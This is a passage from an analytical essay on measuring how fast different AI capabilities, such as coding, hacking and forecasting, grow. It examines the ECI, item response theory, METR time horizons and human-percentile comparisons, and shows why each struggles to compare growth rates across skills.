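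Two features of the index matter for comparing coding, hacking and forecasting. First, it includes many coding benchmarks and a few on hacking, but not ForecastBench, so progress in forecasting contributes only if it accompanies progress in other areas. Second, it uses whole-benchmark averages, because results on individual questions often aren't public. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions. A field with many separate benchmarks can therefore skew the index towards its own results.

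### Why one index can't show two speeds

The ECI gives each model a single number, so it can't show coding rising faster than foresight. If the two skills do grow at different speeds, the difference either appears elsewhere in the fit or is lost.

Suppose coding ability and foresight could be measured in a shared unit, and that coding ability rose by 2 units a year, foresight by 1, and the fitted index by 1.5. Suppose also that each skill had one fixed test with a slope of 1. The log-odds of a correct answer on the coding test would rise by 2 a year, 0.5 more than the index predicts. If the analyst re-estimated each test's difficulty every year, the coding test would seem to get easier by 0.5 units a year, although its questions hadn't changed, and the forecasting test would seem to get harder by the same amount. This is called parameter drift, and in principle it could reveal that the skills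 are improving at different rates.

In the two-parameter version, however, the slopes can also differ between tests. The analyst can give the coding test a slope of 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 and the forecasting test a slope of 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. An index rising by 1.5 a year then predicts yearly log-odds gains of exactly 2 on the coding test and 1 on the forecasting test. The model fits perfectly with no drift, because the different slopes account for the difference in growth rates.

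The analyst also can't infer relative growth rates from the slopes alone, because a steep slope may mean that a test's questions are close together in difficulty. ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice WeirdML's. This could be because models improved faster at abstract puzzles than at WeirdML's machine-learning problems, or because ARC-AGI's puzzles are closer together in difficulty. The benchmark averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

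A change in relative speed is easier to see. If coding sped up halfway through the period while foresight kept its earlier pace, no single slope would fit both halves, and the errors, or residuals, would show a pattern. The clearest patterns so far are differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

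Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these can't be used to compare long-term progress between fields, because the method scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

To calculate a coding index, Epoch AI keeps the slopes and difficulties from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only its coding scores. In the earlier example, coding log-odds rise by 2 a year and the slope is 1.33, so the coding index rises by 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 a year. Forecasting log-odds rise by 1 a year and the slope is 0.67, so the forecasting index also rises by 1.5 a year. The two indices rise at the same rate even though coding is improving twice as fast as forecasting. Epoch AI then rescales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This rescaling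 alone would make every index gain 20 points between those two models.

The separate indices are still useful for comparing models with one another. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher on the software index than on the general one. They have scored lower on mathematics, though by less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These differences are relative to what is typical of other AI models, so the indices would not show it if every developer's models had improved twice as fast at software as at mathematics.

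These scales can also show a sudden jump within one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit known weaknesses. The version of Claude Mythos Preview released to selected companies in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. A lead in months doesn't depend on the size of a point on the scale, but it compares hacking skill only with the earlier trend in hacking skill.

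### Models with several abilities

Describing a model that is excellent at coding and poor at forecasting takes at least two numbers. Before adding a second number, one can check how much a single number leaves out.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, than for benchmarks in different categories (0.79 against 0.68).

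Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for the dimensions underlying benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then further sums that each capture the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was only borderline statistically significant. A model's score on it rose with its ability to carry out long tasks with tools and fell with its ability in vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

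The analysis had to fill in many missing scores using the most similar models, which could make unusual models look more ordinary than they are. Even so, it matters here why one dimension explains so much, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

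Coding and foresight should rise together in the deep world, but in the contingent world they could rise at different rates once developers put more effort into one than the other. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities, and gives each benchmark a weight, called a loading, for each of them. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, loadings k₁ and k₂, and a constant d for difficulty, the formula is:

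score = σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − d)

A test of pure coding would have a loading of zero on foresight, while a test of running a long software project might depend on both coding and foresight.

Many different sets of abilities can fit the same scores. Suppose coding ability, θ₁, grows by 2 units a year and foresight, θ₂, grows by 1. Suppose also that the data contain tests of coding alone and tests that depend equally on both abilities, but no test of foresight alone. An analyst could instead define the second ability as θ₁ + θ₂, which grows by 3 units a year. The mixed tests would load only on this new ability, and every predicted score would stay the same, but the second ability would now grow faster than coding instead of more slowly. A test of foresight alone would help, because under the new definition it would need a negative loading on coding, which an analyst could reasonably rule out.

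*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) makes a related criticism of exploratory methods, which extract abilities from the scores and name them afterwards. It argues that the dimensions they find are products of the analysis, and that the method provides no test that could reject them. The paper instead assigns questions to abilities in advance, following the categories of MMLU's designers, and then tests whether that structure fits the data.

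*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tried between one and twelve abilities and chose four. Unlike principal components, these abilities can be correlated. Mathematical skill appeared to depend strongly on the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning depended more on model size. If so, different abilities would grow at different speeds whenever developers increased training data and model size at different rates.

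A 2026 extension of the ECI also uses four abilities, and it is the most direct attempt so far to split the index. Its creators named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions and FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as freelance projects and software engineering |
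| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests |

Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Repeated runs of the computation on the scores alone produced two different sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that human experts, who were among the groups of people included as test-takers, are at least as good as human generalists at everything. The second was that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, though four of them placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

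The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single index, so a single index leaves out some information. The total log-probability it gave those scores was about 1,000 higher, with a standard error of 33. The best models were ahead of every group of people on the science axis but behind the experts on fluid intelligence.

The extension is less helpful for measuring relative growth, mainly because each axis has its own arbitrary unit. Also, when a model has few scores, part of the estimated growth comes from the assumption that new models improve with time. The legacy axis is an extreme case because nobody had run its defining benchmarks on recent frontier models, and the researchers left it out of their forecasts. None of the axes measures foresight, and coding and hacking don't have axes of their own.

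### What it takes to link two axes

In the worked example, model Y linked the easy test to the hard one because it had taken both. Many models have taken tests of both coding and foresight, so they might seem to link those two in the same way.

Y can't link a coding test to a foresight test in this way, because the link relied on Y having the same capability in both tests. If Y has one capability for coding and another for foresight, its coding score can't be used to place it on the foresight axis. Similarly, schools can use students who sit two mathematics exams to convert marks on one into marks on the other. If the same students sat mathematics and French, the results would show who was good at both, but not what level of French is equal to a given level of mathematics.

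Linking the axes requires a quantity known to be the same size on both. This could be an outside unit, such as human working time, or the difference between two groups of people, if there is reason to treat that difference as equal in both skills. Either choice adds an assumption that can't be tested with the AI scores.

A common shortcut is to measure growth in standard deviations, which describe how widely values are spread around their average. The analyst takes the same models on both axes, calculates the standard deviation of their abilities on each, and uses it as that axis's unit. A statement such as "coding rose by 1.2 standard deviations a year and foresight by 1.1" then sounds like a fair comparison.

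The trouble is that most of the spread may itself come from growth. Write a model's ability on one axis as

θ = a + g·t + e

where a is a constant, t is the release date in years, g is the growth rate, and e is how far the model is above or below others released at the same time. If e is unrelated to the date and has standard deviation s, and the release dates have standard deviation T, then:

standard deviation of θ = √(g²T² + s²)

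The standardised growth rate is g divided by this, which simplifies to:

standardised growth = 1 / √(T² + (s/g)²)

When s is small compared with growth over the period, s/g is close to zero and the result is close to 1/T, whatever the value of g. T depends only on release dates, so it is the same for every skill, and the calculation therefore gives nearly equal results for fast and slow growth.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose again that coding and foresight share a unit, and that coding actually grows four times as fast. Suppose also that models are released evenly over three years, which makes T about 0.87 years, and that models released on the same date have a spread of 0.3 units in each skill.

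| | Coding | Foresight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True growth per year | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation across all models | 3.48 | 0.92 | 3.8 |
| Growth in standard deviations per year | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Standardising reduces the difference in growth rates from fourfold to 5%. The remaining difference reflects how closely ability tracks release date for each skill, because the standardised rate equals the correlation between the two, divided by T. A skill that grows slowly but very steadily can therefore have a higher standardised rate than one that grows quickly but unevenly.

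This problem is probably considerable in real data. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly, because models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

For example, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) standardised its own capability index and the ECI on the same 93 model versions. The frontier grew by 1.24 standard deviations a year on one and 1.16 on the other. Standardising was a reasonable way to check whether the paper's economic results depended on the choice of index. The two indices had a correlation of 0.95, so there was little reason to expect different growth rates. But similar figures for coding and foresight would be poor evidence that the two skills grew equally fast.

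An analyst can avoid the effect by measuring the spread only among models released at about the same time. The unit is then s, and the standardised rate is g/s. In the example, this gives 13.3 for coding and 3.3 for foresight, which restores the fourfold difference, but only because the example gave both skills the same s. In reality, s depends on which models companies sell. If they released many small, cheap models that were much worse at coding but only slightly worse at foresight, s would rise for coding, and coding would appear to grow more slowly even though the best models had not changed.

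## Task duration as a common unit

Human working time can link two skills because it is measured the same way for both. Someone can time a programmer fixing a bug and a student solving an equation, and neither time depends on how well any AI does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the current version of the METR paper that introduced time horizons, applied this idea to software. Whether it also works between fields depends on how closely a task's length tracks its difficulty.

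### From task length to time horizon

Where IRT infers a task's difficulty from AI results, Kwa and colleagues used the logarithm of human time. They then had only two numbers to estimate for each model:

success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the logistic function used in IRT. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the slope β.

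A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, for example, has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes. That is a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

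The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but that figure is guesswork. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

Tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in difficulty, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

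The S-shaped curve is a convenient assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses mathematical programming puzzles, compares it with a curve on which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. A model with a one-hour horizon would have a 6% chance at a four-hour task on the exponential curve, compared with 23% on the S-shaped one. On the study's data, though, the two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave roughly similar horizons.

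The choice of curve can distort the estimated horizon. METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The version that gave every model the same slope (β) made the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit, so separate slopes seem to add mostly noise.

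### Timing people

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest. According to Kwa, using ordinary averages would increase the estimated task lengths by about 25%.

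The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. It covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of about 2 seconds, to o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, and on the longer sets of tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time are missing. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures because many had little to do with difficulty. The pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving to a task they were more likely to finish. The researchers calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

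Long tasks often have no timed attempts, because each attempt takes a professional at least a working day and sometimes nobody succeeds. In those cases, a METR researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

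METR compared these estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. These errors probably make the longest tasks look too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. Leaving out failures creates a bias in the opposite direction, and it isn't clear which bias is larger. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

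A long trend can hold despite errors like these. The original tasks ranged over a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, and a fourfold error is only two doublings. Estimates of recent changes in pace are less reliable. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if METR has systematically misjudged its long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

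The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger set, its figure for the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, even though the field and most of the tasks stayed the same. This was mainly because the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell while those for newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

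A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's engineers were much faster than its contractors on METR's own code, and the AI success rates in Kwa and colleagues' study fitted the contractors' times better. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took an engineer five minutes and a contractor 93. No model completed it in about 30 attempts, although the engineer's time put it well within those models' horizons.

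### METR's comparison between fields

In July 2025, Kwa and Vincent Cheng published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR's first attempt to compare growth in different fields by this method. The study used nine benchmarks and models that are now old, but it is still the closest precedent for using hours to compare coding with foresight.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, not its result on each task, so the researchers had to estimate the horizon from the score and the lengths of the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 4, 16 and 64 minutes, and β is 0.6. A horizon of 16 minutes predicts success rates of 77%, 50% and 23%, which average 50%. A horizon of 64 minutes predicts 92%, 77% and 50%, which average 73%. So a model that scores 73% gets a horizon of 64 minutes. If β were 0.3, the same score would give a horizon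 of almost three hours.

| Field | 50% time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable with the others | About 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |

The horizons differed far more in length than in growth rate. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the shorter one stays about two years behind. The growth rates are only loosely "similar", however, because a horizon that doubles every two months grows by a factor of 64 in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 4. None of the nine benchmarks tested forecasting.

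Kwa attributes the short horizons in computer use partly to poor perception. Reading a screen is so easy for people that it adds almost nothing to a task's length, but models can fail at it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark of computer use, also includes many tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI agents. Agents found 44% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour hard, compared with 76% of those that take more than two hours. Physical work is a more extreme case. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

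The July 2025 study excluded benchmarks with a β below 0.25, because task length on them is too weakly related to difficulty. Even at a β of 0.25, a single length is a poor summary of what a model can do, because the model still has a 27% chance of completing tasks sixteen times longer than its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is 47 times shorter.

On benchmarks that ask questions about videos, treating a video's length as the task's duration turned out to be a poor way to measure difficulty. METR found little correlation between length and AI success on these benchmarks, probably because the answer often depends on one short scene. Much of the work of watching a long video can also be divided among people working in parallel. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task for the same reason.

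Freelance pay also failed to predict model success in SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of about 1,400 real freelance programming jobs worth more than a million dollars in total. OpenAI observed no correlation between a job's price and a model's success at it, even though clients should generally pay more for jobs that take longer. Kwa had no explanation. Clients may also pay for urgency, or for how much the problem is costing them. The result counts against Lewis's suggestion that money is the least bad unit, at least for single tasks.

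### What a doubling is worth

The formula shows how a doubling of the horizon affects the chance of success at a particular task. If t stays the same and h doubles, the log-odds rise by β. Therefore:

yearly gain in log-odds = β × doublings per year

Suppose the horizons for two skills both double every six months, with a β of 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and the best model now succeeds half the time at a particular task in each. A year later, the best model's success rate is 77% at the first task and 65% at the second, which takes another year to reach 77%. Success is improving twice as fast in the first skill, even though the doubling times are equal.

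Whether log-odds or doublings are the better measure of progress depends on why β is low. Tasks of the same length may vary a lot in difficulty. This flattens the curve but needn't move the point where it crosses 50%, so the doubling time can still be a fair measure of progress. Alternatively, difficulty may rise only slowly with length, so that each doubling takes only a small gain in ability. Suppose a model's ability rises by 1.2 units in a year in both skills. If doubling a task's length adds 0.6 units of difficulty in one skill and 0.3 in the other, the horizon doubles twice in the first and four times in the second, although the improvement was identical.

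Something like this seems to have happened within software. SWE-bench Verified estimates how long each bug fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues counted each fix in the easiest group as 3.9 minutes, but contractors they timed on four of those fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimate was roughly right for two fixes from a longer group. By underestimating the easiest fixes, the benchmark stretched the lower end of the time scale and made weak models look weaker than they were.

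| | Claude 3 Opus | o1 | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 6.4 minutes | 39 minutes | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 minutes | 51 minutes | 5.9 |

For 2024 models, the researchers calculated a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They think errors in the estimated human times are a likely cause of the gap. If so, a twofold difference in doubling time between coding and foresight could come entirely from how people estimated the human times.

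When human times are missing, they can be estimated from AI results. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a single IRT model to several benchmarks and compares the resulting task difficulties with human times on METR's tasks. The two agree well (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. The paper then uses this relationship to estimate human times for tasks on other benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

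Estimating a task's length from how hard AI models find it may be a good way to fill gaps in a dataset, but it can't be used to compare growth rates. A hacking task's estimated length is the length of a METR task that models find equally hard. Because the fit gives each model a single ability score, the model's horizon comes out the same for hacking as for software, even if its real abilities differ. A fair comparison requires timing people on the tasks in both fields.

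### A flat stretch in METR's own tasks

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty within software, as METR's formula assumes. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve that could bend but never fall. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so one tenfold increase in task length can add much less difficulty than another.

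A flexible curve could have fit noise. To check, the researchers divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. On average, the new curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve scoring measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era.

Recordings of METR's contractors suggest why the curve might be flat there. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So a ten-minute task with long instructions may be no harder than a four-minute task with short ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't make this connection, and nobody seems to have tested it.

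A model whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has gained almost two doublings but very little ability. Two doublings above half an hour represent a much larger gain. A comparison between coding in 2023 and another skill in 2026 could therefore be wrong even if both sets of human times were perfect, because a doubling might represent a different gain in ability for each skill.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking two things before interpreting any time horizon. The first is whether task length predicts AI success at all. It does for METR's software tasks overall, but they cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found length a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. The second is whether equal multiples of length correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Even for METR's tasks, this does not hold between 2 and 30 minutes.

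Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into time. After a simple rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track software ability well even where its minutes are misleading, and they don't dispute the exponential trend. This is reassuring about coding alone but helps less in comparing coding with another skill, because an ability score has its own arbitrary unit, which using time was meant to avoid.

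### Could forecasting have a time horizon?

In the 2025 AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, host Daniel Filan raises an objection that applies strongly to forecasting. Most people can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who know how, although it's clearly harder in some sense. Timing only people who can already do a task leaves out the years they spent learning how.

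Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, replied that this is partly intentional. AI models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems while failing at errands such as booking a flight. Ordinary benchmarks measure how much expertise a problem requires, and METR wanted to measure something closer to the number of actions a task takes. Rein called this intuition "mushy" and the question open. If the intuition is roughly right, a time horizon mostly measures the ability to stay on track through a long task, which is a large part of programming and probably a smaller part of forecasting.

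A forecasting question can be hard because the evidence is scarce or because the outcome depends on chance. More work doesn't always help with either, and no amount of research improves a forecast of a fair coin toss. An experienced forecaster might spend ten minutes on an almost unanswerable question about a coup and two hours on a fairly predictable one about a budget, because there are more documents to read about the budget.

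Forecasting also has no natural finishing point. A programming task lasts until the code works, but a forecaster can give a probability immediately and then refine it for as long as seems worthwhile. The time people spend on a forecast would therefore mostly reflect how much effort they chose to make.

One could instead measure a forecast's difficulty by the time between the forecast and the event. Predictions about next year are usually less accurate than predictions about next week, so this might be a reasonable scale within forecasting. But lead time is calendar time, and a forecast for next year may take no more work than one for next week, so lead time can't be converted into hours of programming work.

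A better option is to fix the time and measure the quality. METR did this for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks on which people can keep improving their score. It gave people eight hours and used the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI. Researchers could similarly give forecasters different amounts of time for the same questions, and define an AI's horizon as the time people need to match its accuracy. Suppose the results for people looked like this:

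| Time per question | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.094 |

When an AI improves from 0.120 to 0.100, its horizon rises from 10 minutes to an hour, or 2.6 doublings. If it then improves to 0.095, its horizon rises to 10 hours, which is another 3.3 doublings for a quarter of the gain in accuracy. At 0.093 it has no measurable horizon, because people can't match it even with 100 hours. Growth in the horizon would speed up and then become infinite just because people had stopped benefiting from extra time. Several AI systems were already level with superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, so a horizon defined this way might reach that point soon, if it hasn't already.

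Anticipating side effects may suit the method better. Researchers could hide several dangerous consequences in a proposed change to a computer system and time experts as they look for them. Such a task has a right answer, and finding it could take anything from a minute to several days. The researchers would still have to check that problems that take people longer are also harder for AI.

METR's existing tasks test this kind of foresight very little. Few of them penalize a single mistake, and their environments rarely change unless the agent acts. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, including irreversible mistakes and a changing environment. AI agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier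 and the less messy half. This is some evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing its growth. However, even the messiest of these tasks had no more than 8 of the 16 features, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

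## Human percentiles and crossing dates

Another way to use people as a common measure, besides timing them, is to give them and an AI the same test and count how many people the AI beats. An AI that does better than 70% of them is at the 70th percentile of that group, whether the scores are percentages, Brier scores or chess ratings.

### Scoring AI by the people it beats

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes using human percentiles to measure AI's thinking in general. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds.) The paper lists ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. People and the AI take several tests of each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. The system then gets a percentile for each faculty. For example, it might beat 95% of people at memory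 but only 30% at social cognition.

A percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scale doesn't affect it. Percentiles also put every skill on the same range from 0 to 100, with 50 always marking the middle of the group. But if AI went from the 20th to the 80th percentile in coding and from the 20th to the 50th in forecasting, it wouldn't follow that coding had grown twice as fast. The most obvious reason is that the two skills may be measured against very different groups of people.

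### Who is in the group

Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The Levels of AGI scheme, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, instead uses percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for "Competent" AI, the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Most adults can't program, so a model that writes simple working programs is above the median of Burnell and colleagues' sample but may be far below the median of people who program for a living.

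The best-known dispute over a reference group concerns GPT-4's score on the American bar exam, which OpenAI reported as around the 90th percentile. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) found that this figure holds against people who took the February exam in Illinois, many of whom had failed in July. Against first-time takers, he estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays. He told the New York State Bar Association that a comparison with actual lawyers should include only people who passed. This would lower GPT-4's percentile further, because GPT-4 outscored everyone who failed.

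The group of people an AI is compared with also affects how large an improvement looks. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the reported gain was 80 percentile points on the bar exam but 40 on the LSAT, the law-school admission test. Weak test-takers can exaggerate a gain if many of them scored in the range the AI has just passed.

In forecasting, the percentile of a selected group of experts can change from one contest to the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) reports on a contest in which 508 readers of the blog and other volunteers gave probabilities for 71 events. The median superforecaster beat 84% of the other participants. *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), from the same blog, puts the median superforecaster at only the 70th percentile in the next year's contest, which had about 3,300 entrants. An AI that matched the median superforecaster in both years would have dropped 14 percentile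 points, though it isn't clear why the figure fell, because the questions and the superforecasters also changed.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological skills, asks developers to state how many people they measured, how they recruited them and what their "experts" are expert in. This makes mismatched groups easier to spot, but someone comparing coding with forecasting still has to choose which groups to treat as equivalent. METR's human times come mostly from professionals, while ForecastBench measured the public and superforecasters. It's hard to say which forecasters correspond to a programmer with five years' experience.

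In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) suggest using the world population as the comparison group for every skill. Nobody can test a representative sample of it, so they gave language models a known group's results on a question and asked them to estimate how the whole world would do. They checked this method by estimating a full sample's results from a subgroup's. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup results. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. They also correlated less closely with the true results than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.5 to 0.7, against 0.83), so the adjustment seems to have reduced accuracy there.

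### How much people differ

Even when two skills are measured against the same group of people, a gain of ten percentiles can represent very different amounts of improvement. Suppose both skills are measured in the same unit and people average 100 in each. Scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 in skill A and 20 in skill B. An AI starts at 90 in each skill and gains 5 units a year.

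| Year | AI's score in both skills | Percentile in A | Percentile in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 95 | 16 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 105 | 84 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 98 | 69 |

The AI improves equally in both skills but gains 96 percentile points in skill A and 38 in skill B. Its progress in skill A also seems to speed up and then slow down, because most people score near the middle.

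Real skills appear to differ in this way. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives examples. The fastest sprinters are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres, but the top researchers in a laboratory are often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam contest, a mathematics competition for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* suggests that in many mental tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. If so, a steadily improving AI would reach the median quickly and then take a long time to reach the top.

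An analyst could correct for this by measuring how widely people vary in coding and in foresight. But that requires using the same unit for both, which the percentiles were supposed to replace.

Another option is to count standard deviations, as IQ scores do. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* applies the IQ scale to AI, scoring it by how rare a person must be to match it. About one person in 6 has an IQ above 115, and about one in 750 has an IQ above 145. On this scale, the AI in the example would gain one standard deviation a year in skill A and a quarter of one in skill B. The apparent changes of pace disappear, but skill A still seems to grow four times as fast.

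Romero and colleagues also use rarity to define difficulty, with each level on their scales meant to divide the share of people who succeed by a fixed number, originally 10. When they estimated this number for each ability, they got about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. The levels could be rescaled so that each step divides the share by the same number for every ability, but equal rarity doesn't mean an equal gap in ability. A one-in-a-thousand sprinter is only somewhat faster than an average one, while a one-in-a-thousand mathematician can solve problems that most people can't start.

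### After the AI passes everyone

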